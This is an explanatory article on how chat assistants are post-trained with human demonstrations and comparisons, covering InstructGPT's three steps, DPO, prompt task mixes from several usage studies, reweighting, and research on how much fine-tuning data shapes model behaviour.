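# Task mix and labeller disagreement in the training data of chat assistants

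## How a chat assistant is trained on human demonstrations and comparisons

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that replies to requests in ordinary language. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers adapt the pretrained model to answer requests, using a far smaller set of prompts, example answers and judgements of answers. Two features of this smaller set strongly influence how the assistant behaves. One is the task mix, which is the proportion of each kind of request, such as story-writing or factual question answering. The other is labeller disagreement. Labellers, the people who write and judge answers for the developer, often disagree about which of two answers is better.

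### What a pretrained model does with an instruction

A pretrained model continues text. When a user types an instruction, the model produces something that could plausibly come next on a page containing that instruction, which may not be an answer. Fortune (2022) reported that a customer who asked GPT-3, which OpenAI was then selling access to, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back more requests of the same sort. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives several similar examples. When given a recipe and asked for a shopping list, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, with the baking time and temperature. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story prompts in French.

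GPT-3 failed in these ways despite having relevant knowledge. It did answer one of the team's questions about a piece of computer code about half the time, and it followed instructions better when the prompt opened with a few worked examples (a "few-shot" prompt). OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), attributes the failures partly to the training objective, since predicting the next word of internet text is a different task from doing what a user wants. On this view, post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities that the model already has. One reason OpenAI gave is that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which is too little to teach the model much that is new. This also means that a small dataset strongly influences how the finished assistant behaves.

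### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made the InstructGPT models from GPT-3, and much later work followed their procedure. Earlier researchers had used the same method for narrower tasks such as summarising text. Ouyang's team applied it to the whole range of requests customers sent, with about 40 contractors as labellers.

First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labellers write demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. Next, labellers compare answers that the model has written, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the assistant answers new prompts and the reward model scores its answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The three steps had separate datasets of roughly 13,000, 33,000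 and 31,000 training prompts, respectively.

| Step | What labellers supplied for each prompt | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent in by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One answer | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The figure of 11,295 overstates the variety of what labellers wrote. Some wrote an instruction with several example questions and answers, and the team then generated several training prompts from each instruction by sampling different examples.

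### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues give, modelled on real usage, reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose this prompt turns up in all three datasets. In the first step a labeller reads it and writes the reply that a good assistant would give, perhaps five numbered suggestions that begin with asking for a new project and end with calling an old mentor. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model so that this reply becomes more probable. It does so by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly:

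$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the labeller's answer to it, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer to that prompt. The loss is the average negative log probability of the answers. It would be zero only if the model assigned probability 1 to every demonstrated answer. The model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

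This is the same loss as in pretraining, but the data and some practical details differ. The publisher Manning mentions two of these details, smaller batches and prompt masking, in its outline of a textbook chapter on the subject. Masking leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to answer the career question without being trained to predict the question itself.

A model's loss is a poor guide to how good an assistant it is. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on demonstrations held back from training showed that it was overfitting after the first pass, but further passes still improved the ratings people gave its answers. This is probably because the career prompt has thousands of good answers, and the loss penalises the model for preferring any wording other than the one a particular labeller chose.

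Fine-tuning on demonstrations also makes the later steps possible. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that most of them require a model with some basic ability to follow instructions. If the model responded to the career prompt with four more prompts, a labeller would have no answers to compare.

### Comparisons and the reward model

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason for the turn to comparisons. A comparison also includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks.

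For the career prompt, the fine-tuned model now writes, say, four answers. Answer A has five specific ideas, B has five vague ones, C has eight ideas although the user wanted five, and D is a paragraph on the causes of burnout with no list. A labeller ranks them A, B, C, D. That ranking gives six comparisons, such as A over B, and a ranking of nine answers would give 36. The InstructGPT team asked for rankings for this reason, and ended up with about ten times as many comparisons as prompts.

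The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score or reward $r$. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In this formula, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. This allowed the InstructGPT team to shift the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged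 0.

The reward model learns its scores from the comparisons by minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred (the winner), $y_l$ is the loser, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the comparisons. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and D a score of −0.5. The labeller did prefer A, so this pair adds only 0.13 to the sum behind the average. Had the labeller preferred D, the pair would have added 2.13, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other.

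This method assumes, as Rafailov and colleagues state, that the preferences come from a hidden reward function, which the reward model estimates. The function is the same for every labeller. If two labellers disagree about the career answers because one likes blunt advice and the other likes encouragement, the formula cannot represent that difference and treats their choices as random draws from the same probability. The InstructGPT data would seldom have revealed such a split, because most comparisons were judged by only one labeller to keep costs down.

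There are alternatives to the Bradley-Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that any scoring that puts the answers in the right order should be enough to pick out the best one. The size of the gaps between scores matters more in the next step, where the developer trades reward off against a penalty.

### Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores

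No labeller takes part in the third step. The assistant receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving out one later addition, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

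The answer $y$ now comes from the assistant in training, $\pi_\theta$, while the model from the first step, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, stays fixed as a reference. The second term is a penalty that grows as the assistant diverges from the reference, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Suppose the assistant writes a new answer to the career prompt that scores 1.2, and it is about 22,000 times as likely to write that answer as the reference model is. A ratio this large is not unusual for a whole paragraph of text. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so with $\beta$ at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 1.0.

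The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that labellers ranked. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, so without the penalty, training can push the assistant towards a few odd answers that happen to score well. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gave poor results in the team's tests. Setting it to 2 did too, presumably because the assistant could then hardly change. The team later mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this stage to stop the model from getting worse at some academic language tasks.

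Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Many of these labellers had also supplied the training data, which ought to favour InstructGPT, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. Ratings were higher for GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt than without one, higher again after training on demonstrations, and higher still after reinforcement learning, so both the demonstrations and the comparisons seem to have helped.

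### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score $r$ in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO training. Each comparison directly pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the other.

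### How current pipelines differ

Developers have kept the order of the steps but automated much of the labour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline in full, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. The first stage uses about 2.2 million prompts, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000, and the developers experimented with the mix of tasks.

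Other models wrote most of the demonstrations. For many of the comparisons, the team used no judge. They paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model of the same family and counted the strong model's answer as the winner. For others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter version, further fine-tuning on the strong model's answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak model's, raised it to 72.9.

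In the reinforcement learning stage, programs supply many of the rewards. One compares a mathematical result with the known answer, another runs code against tests, and a third checks whether a reply meets stated constraints. None of these programs could score a reply to the career prompt, which has no correct answer. For open-ended requests like it, Ettinger and colleagues had another language model read the reply and give it a score between 0 and 1. These scores still depend on a judgement of quality, made by a model that the developer chooses.

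Two of InstructGPT's faults may have come from its training data. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set held too few prompts with false premises. The model also hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer, such as what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Anyone assembling such data has to decide which prompts to collect, what standard labellers should apply to the answers, and whose judgements to train on when labellers disagree.

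## Deciding which types of prompt to collect

A developer who wants an assistant to handle everyday requests has to find out, or guess, what people will ask. The InstructGPT team had an unusual advantage because OpenAI's customers were already sending prompts to its models. The team sorted these prompts into ten types and published the share of each, and other developers later used these shares to set the mix of prompts in their own data.

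### The ten InstructGPT categories

Contractors assigned each prompt to a category. The shares below come from Ouyang and colleagues, and the descriptions are based on sample prompts they wrote to resemble real ones.

| Category | Share | What the user wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | New text written to a description | An advert for a product, aimed at parents on Facebook |
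| Open QA | 12.4% | An answer from general knowledge | "Who built the statue of liberty?" |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Several ideas or suggestions | Ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | The next turn of a conversation, often in character | A reply from Marv, a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewrite | 6.6% | The user's text in another form | A very formal text made more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | A shorter version of the user's text | A passage summed up for a second-grader |
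| Classification | 3.5% | A label or rating | How sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | Something else, or something unclear | "start with where" |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | An answer from supplied text or options | The moral of a story pasted into the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | Particular items picked out of a text | All the place names in a news article |

The boundaries between categories are loose. The team filed translation into Spanish under rewriting, and a request to name the programming language of some code under classification. Neither code nor mathematics has its own category. *Datasets for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, extended the scheme to fifteen classes, adding code, mathematics, reasoning, translation, role-play and social norms. Infinity-Chat, a later collection of open-ended prompts, divides such prompts more finely.

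These shares describe the prompts in the comparison dataset. The mix for reinforcement learning was similar, but the table is a poor guide to the demonstrations, which InstructGPT learned from first. Labellers wrote most of the demonstration prompts, which averaged 408 tokens, against 199 for the comparison prompts. About 27% of the demonstration prompts were closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information in the prompt, compared with 19% of the comparison prompts.

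### Where the prompts came from

At the start OpenAI had few suitable prompts to collect. Customers seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly. They wrote openings for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped at number three. To train the first InstructGPT model, the team asked labellers to write prompts of three kinds:

- **Plain** prompts were any task the labeller could think of, as long as the tasks were varied.
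- **Few-shot** prompts consisted of an instruction with several questions and answers, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by labelled tweets. From an instruction with five such pairs, the team could make five training examples, each with one pair as the task and the other four as context.
- **User-based** prompts followed the uses that people had described when applying to join the waiting list for OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants, a separate labeller first turned the applications into vague descriptions of tasks.

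OpenAI released the resulting model in early 2021 and began collecting the prompts people sent to it. These came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified customers that it might train on their prompts. The team left out prompts from customers' finished products, where consent was harder to get.

Raw logs overrepresent heavy users, so the team capped the number of prompts from any one user at 200. Without a cap, a customer who tested 5,000 versions of one advert could supply about 15% of a set of 33,000 prompts. The team also removed prompts that shared a long opening, which catches prompts resent with a different ending. It assigned all of each user's prompts to only one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise the test set could have contained near-copies of training prompts, which would have made the model look better than it was.

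People ask a model for what they think it can do, and these rules don't remove that more basic bias. Logs from an early InstructGPT model therefore contain requests suited to that model. Similarly, the share of ChatGPT messages about images jumped after OpenAI released a new image generator in 2025.

### No Robots and Dolly

No Robots is a set of 10,000 English prompts and answers written by people, which Hugging Face released in 2023. Its builders used the InstructGPT shares almost exactly as quotas. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists 4,560 generation prompts (45.6%), 1,240 open QA prompts (12.4%) and 1,120 brainstorming prompts (11.2%). The only substantive change is that 350 coding prompts replace the "other" category. No Robots consists of demonstrations, which are used in the first training step, but OpenAI had measured this mix in data for the second. Because the builders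 chose the shares in advance, the match with the InstructGPT table is not evidence that users in 2023 wanted the same things.

Databricks, a data software company, used categories from InstructGPT but not their proportions. Thousands of its employees wrote the Dolly dataset in 2023, and *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 15,011 records in it. Databricks says employees could write for any of eight categories, seven from InstructGPT and one free-form. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the free-form category as "general QA". The eight categories leave out chat and rewriting, so there was no dedicated category for requests to improve a clumsy email, which is one of the most common things people now ask an assistant to do.

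How Databricks collected the data also affected which prompts it got. It kept the guidelines short so that more employees would finish the task, and it warned users of the dataset that contributors might not have followed them strictly. Halfway through, it let employees answer each other's questions, but only ones they could reasonably expect to get right. That probably improved the answers, but it probably also favoured questions that an employee of a software company finds easy.

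### The comparison with academic task collections

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, researchers already had large instruction collections such as FLAN and T0, which each combine many academic language datasets and add an instruction to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, then had labellers compare both models' responses to customers' prompts with InstructGPT's. The labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

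The team gave two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also thought the inputs in academic datasets weren't varied enough.

The 78% and 79% figures don't isolate the effect of prompt types, because InstructGPT also had answers that labellers had written for the purpose and a stage of preference training that the other two models lacked. A fairer comparison uses the SFT baseline, which OpenAI trained on demonstrations alone. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to this baseline only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27%. The baseline won without preference training and on about 13,000 training prompts, against a million for the other models.

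The Bradley-Terry formula converts win rates into score gaps, which give a rough idea of how much each difference mattered. The baseline's 70% win rate over FLAN corresponds to a gap of about 0.86 points, and InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the baseline to about 1.0. By this measure, the change of demonstrations accounts for nearly as much of InstructGPT's lead over FLAN as preference training does. The estimate is crude, because the two gaps together imply that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time, and it won 78% of the time in the direct comparison.

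Even the baseline comparison doesn't separate the effect of prompt types from that of answer style. Length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the demonstrations were often short too, with half of the answers to labeller-written prompts having 18 tokens or fewer. But labellers wrote those answers to please a user, whereas academic answers are written to match a marking scheme. The 57% figure also comes from the comparison data, and the baseline never trained on that mix. The test used prompts from OpenAI's own customers, which gave the baseline an advantage. The result is good evidence that a large academic collection is a poor substitute for data made with users in mind, but much weaker evidence for any particular mix of prompt types.

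### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements of later use. The researchers took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model assign one message from each to one of 24 categories, which they grouped into seven topics. Staff never read the messages. The shares below are for mid-2025, except the self-expression figure, which covers the whole period and leaves out greetings. The table omits the seventh topic, for unclear and other messages. The last column is only an approximate match.

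| ChatGPT topic | Share | What it includes | Nearest InstructGPT categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health, creative ideas | Open QA, brainstorming, generation |
| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes | Open QA, some brainstorming |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, messages, translation, summaries, fiction | Rewrite, summarisation, generation |
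| Multimedia | 7% | Making and analysing images | None |
| Technical help | 5% | Programming, calculation, data analysis | Several |
| Self-expression | 2.4% | Relationships, games and role-play | Chat |

The two schemes do not map one to one because they divide requests by different criteria. InstructGPT's categories mostly describe an operation, particularly whether the user supplies a text to work on, while ChatGPT's topics tend to describe purpose and subject. A request for a marathon training plan is practical guidance in the ChatGPT scheme but could be generation or brainstorming in the InstructGPT one, depending on the wording. Chat was a distinct format in 2022, when a customer might paste in a scripted dialogue for the model to continue, whereas every message in ChatGPT is part of a chat. The populations also differ, since the first table describes people trying out a developer tool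 and the second describes the general public.

Requests for new text make up a much smaller share of ChatGPT messages than of the InstructGPT prompts, and the gap looks too large to be a product of the labels. Generation was 45.6% of the InstructGPT prompts. In ChatGPT, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% over the year, and about two-thirds of writing messages ask for changes to a text the user supplied, such as editing, translation or a summary. Requests for wholly new text therefore made up only around a tenth of messages. Some practical guidance would also have counted as generation in 2022, but adding that whole topic would still leave the total below 45.6%. A team that copied the 2022 shares today would probably collect too many requests for new stories and adverts, and too few for advice or edits.

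Any such target goes out of date quickly. Information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of messages in the same year. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that by August 2026 multimedia had reached 7.8% and was the fastest-growing use, although guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses. Technical help fell from 12% to 5%, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. A developer would be wrong to take the 5% as a sign of low demand for code.

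### Who is missing from the logs

For most of the InstructGPT project, customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, so users were skewed towards the company's own contacts. Over 96% of the data was in English. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

The ChatGPT study leaves out users who said they were under 18, people who were not logged in, everyone who had opted out of training, and all business and education accounts. The current version of the data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), still excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

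Broad categories can also hide what people in a particular country need. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's study, collected the full chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and grouped the conversations by similarity. The largest cluster in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2%. Current affairs made up 7.0% of conversations in Nigeria, and self-reflection 5.5% in Brazil. OpenAI's scheme puts questions about symptoms and religious practice in the same category, practical guidance. The participants were paid online workers and two-thirds were men, so the percentages describe that group and not the four countries.

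Their results also show that a simple language filter can change the task mix. Keeping only the English conversations in the Indian data would remove about 11% of those in which the user wanted a task done and 31% of those in which the user mainly shared feelings or reflections. Most of the personal conversations that the researchers read also contained a request, and the personal details made a useful answer possible. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A labeller told to invent a health question would probably write something shorter and more general.

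Developers without their own product often use public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that these users chose an unusual interface, which skews the data towards technical people. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by studying 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website. Anthropic ran the analysis so that the chats stayed private. The researchers grouped requests into nine areas, including software, coursework and legal or financial guidance. These areas match neither of OpenAI's schemes.

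Shao and colleagues also found that about 24% of legal and financial conversations were high-stakes, compared with 12% across all areas. They counted a conversation as high-stakes if a mistake could be irreversible or have a major public, financial or legal impact. These conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the most trivial. Some rare requests therefore deserve more training data than their share of the logs suggests, and a set of mostly single-turn prompts, like No Robots, leaves out much of how people handle serious requests.

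### Reweighting a pool to a target mix

Once a developer has chosen a target mix, the prompts already collected will rarely match it. The usual correction gives each category $k$ a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{target share of } k}{\text{pool share of } k}$$

Suppose a team has 10,000 prompts, drawn mainly from academic datasets, and wants the InstructGPT mix.

| Category | In the pool | Pool share | Target share | Weight | After reweighting |
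|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open QA | 4,000 | 40% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1,240 |
| Generation | 2,000 | 20% | 45.6% | 2.28 | 4,560 |
| Classification | 2,000 | 20% | 3.5% | 0.175 | 350 |
| Brainstorming | 200 | 2% | 11.2% | 5.6 | 1,120 |
| All others | 1,800 | 18% | 27.3% | 1.52 | 2,730 |

Brainstorming has a weight of 5.6, so its 200 prompts would appear 5.6 times each on average, with 80 appearing five times and 120 six times. The team discards most of its open QA and classification prompts. It could instead keep one copy of everything and multiply each example's loss by its weight, which gives the same balance over a full pass through the data.

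Either way, the team still has only 200 different brainstorming prompts. If one has a bad answer, that answer counts 5.6 times as much. Over the 16 passes that InstructGPT's demonstrations received, the model would train on each brainstorming prompt about 90 times and could memorize particular answers.

How much harm this does seems to depend on what the team is training. Extra passes over the demonstrations helped InstructGPT despite the overfitting, but its reward model was more sensitive to repetition. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer appeared in three to eight separate updates, depending on how many answers the labeller had ranked. The reward model then overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

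Repeating the prompts in a small category also magnifies errors in the category labels. If the team mislabels 1% of its 4,000 open QA prompts as brainstorming, those 40 prompts join the 200 real brainstorming prompts, and one in six of the prompts it repeats will be the wrong type.

The team could avoid repetition by only discarding prompts, but the scarcest category would then limit the size of the whole set. If 200 brainstorming prompts have to make up 11.2% of the total, the set can contain at most about 1,785 prompts, and more than 80% of the pool would be discarded. Writing another 920 brainstorming prompts would fill that category's quota of 1,120 without any copies. If a type is absent from the pool, the only option is to add new prompts, because reweighting can't increase a share of zero.

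## What a model learns from the types of prompt it is trained on

Reweighting a pool of prompts is useful only if the types of prompt in the training set affect what the assistant can do. They affect it less than one might expect. A model fine-tuned only on poems will often write a usable recipe, because it learned most of what it needs during pretraining. The fine-tuning examples have more influence on the form of the answers, such as their length and layout, and on whether the model guesses when it lacks the facts.

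### Training on answers without prompts

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning a model needs before it follows instructions. They used two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and an early Olmo model, and the 1,030 demonstrations from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They trained one copy of each model on prompts and answers, as usual, and another on the answers alone, with an empty string in place of each prompt.

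Both copies then answered the prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The answer-only copy beat the ordinary copy 43.3% of the time for Llama 2 and 43.7% for Olmo. The pretrained models beat the ordinary copy only 2.4% and 4.7% of the time.

One possible explanation is that the answers revealed the prompts by restating them. Slightly under 10% of the answers began with such a restatement. When the researchers removed most of these restatements and trained Olmo again, the answer-only copy still won 43.3% of the time.

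Hewitt and colleagues think that a pretrained model already connects requests with suitable answers. To check, they took pairs of prompts from another dataset and measured how often a model gave a prompt's own answer a higher probability than the other prompt's answer. Pretrained Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 77.4%. A pretrained model asked for a tiramisu recipe therefore tends to favour a recipe over a cover letter. But like GPT-3 when it replied with more story prompts, it gives a still higher probability to text that isn't an answer. Training on answers of any sort makes it more likely that an answer will get the highest probability. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, a separate 2024 paper, tried the same method and also concluded that pretrained models can already process instructions.

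### Training on a single task

The answer-only models had still been trained on a thousand examples of good assistant answers. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on prompts and answers from a single task, whose answers would be wrong for almost any other request. The table gives each model's win rate against ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
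| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every task except chess produced a model that could follow general instructions to some extent. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model listed states with their origins, each after a hyphen like the ones in its ingredient lists. The chess model wrote a chess game. The researchers suspect that chess failed partly because nearly all games open with one of a few moves. A model can learn to start every answer with one of those moves, and the most likely continuation is then the rest of a game.

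The maths model used the style of its training data mainly for prompts that resembled maths problems. It answered other prompts normally, but often ended those answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how the maths dataset marks a final answer.

### A model adapted with three rules

If so many kinds of training work, the change from a pretrained model to one that follows instructions may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change by hand, with no training at all. At each step they multiplied the pretrained model's probability for the next word $w$ by a probability from a set of rules:

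$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The rules make three changes:

- They raise the probability of ending the answer a little with every word.
- They lower the probability of any word that the answer already contains.
- They change the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. For example, "I" and "We" become less likely, because the pretrained model often began mistaken refusals with them.

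With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons with an ordinarily fine-tuned model, about as many as the best single-task model won. Its win rate fell to 16.3% without the word list, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 10.4% without the rule for ending the answer, so much of what the pretrained model lacked was the ability to end its answers.

These results have limits. The poetry model won only 23% of its comparisons, against a model trained on just 1,030 examples. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the pretrained Llama 2 is about 3.7 points behind ordinary fine-tuning, the poetry model 1.2 and the answer-only model 0.3. So a narrow dataset closes most of the gap, but the remaining gap is large enough for users to notice. The researchers also tuned the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, and they considered only one of their three published sample answers really good. Both models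 are small and old by current standards, and the judge was a language model. Llama 2 may have been pretrained on some instruction data, although Olmo's developers added none on purpose and Olmo's results were similar.

### Diversity, quality and quantity in LIMA

Zhou and colleagues had already argued that fine-tuning needs few examples. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations, 750 of them from online forums and how-to articles. People rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65%.

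Zhou and colleagues investigated what makes such a small dataset work by training 7-billion-parameter models on different data and having GPT-3.5 score the answers from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity:** 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions.
- **Quality:** Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the score by 0.5 points.
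- **Quantity:** Up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

The diversity comparison is suggestive, but the two sources differ in other ways, as the team acknowledged. In the main dataset, wikiHow answers averaged 1,811 tokens and Stack Exchange answers about 525. The quality filter also removed answers that were short, very long or in the first person, so some of the 0.5-point difference may reflect style. The quantity result applies only to adding more data from the same source. Another experiment suggests that a larger and broader mix does help. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 crowd-written conversations and another on the much larger Tülu 3 collection. The Tülu 3 copy followed 71.7% of a set of checkable instructions, compared with 57.5% for the other.

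A few examples are sometimes enough to change a particular behaviour. The LIMA model often failed to follow the request in long conversations, because all its training examples had a single turn. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. From six examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with set headings, the model learned to follow other structures too. For example, it could write a marketing plan under headings a user specified, although the training set contained no marketing plans.

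### Later evidence on the superficial alignment hypothesis

Work on newer models supports much of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program has to be to make a pretrained model do well at a task. A few kilobytes can be enough for maths, translation or instruction following. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) tests Olmo 2 models before and after fine-tuning to see how well they follow the objects in a story. Fine-tuning raised scores by up to 52.4 points on open questions. It did not improve scores on an implicit version of the test, where one model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

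There is also evidence that fine-tuning changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that later training largely preserved how models represent a text but changed how they use that representation to answer a question. The change involved early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgements. The hypothesis therefore seems roughly right about where knowledge comes from, but too strong if it means that fine-tuning affects only style.

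Similarity between training and test tasks is also an imperfect guide to which data will help. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and found that how predictable the training text already was to the pretrained model often forecast the gains better than the text's similarity to the benchmark did.

### Whether models use the instruction

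A model can score well on a task without making much use of the instruction. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on hundreds of academic tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They then trained new models with the definition reduced to a list of the allowed labels for classification tasks and deleted for other tasks. The new models scored almost as well on unfamiliar tasks as those trained on full definitions. Training on worked examples with wrong answers in the right format also barely lowered scores when there were 50 or fewer training items per task.

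Much of the gain seems to have come from learning the answer format. With one training item per task, the share of classification answers that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, about what picking a valid label at random gives (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

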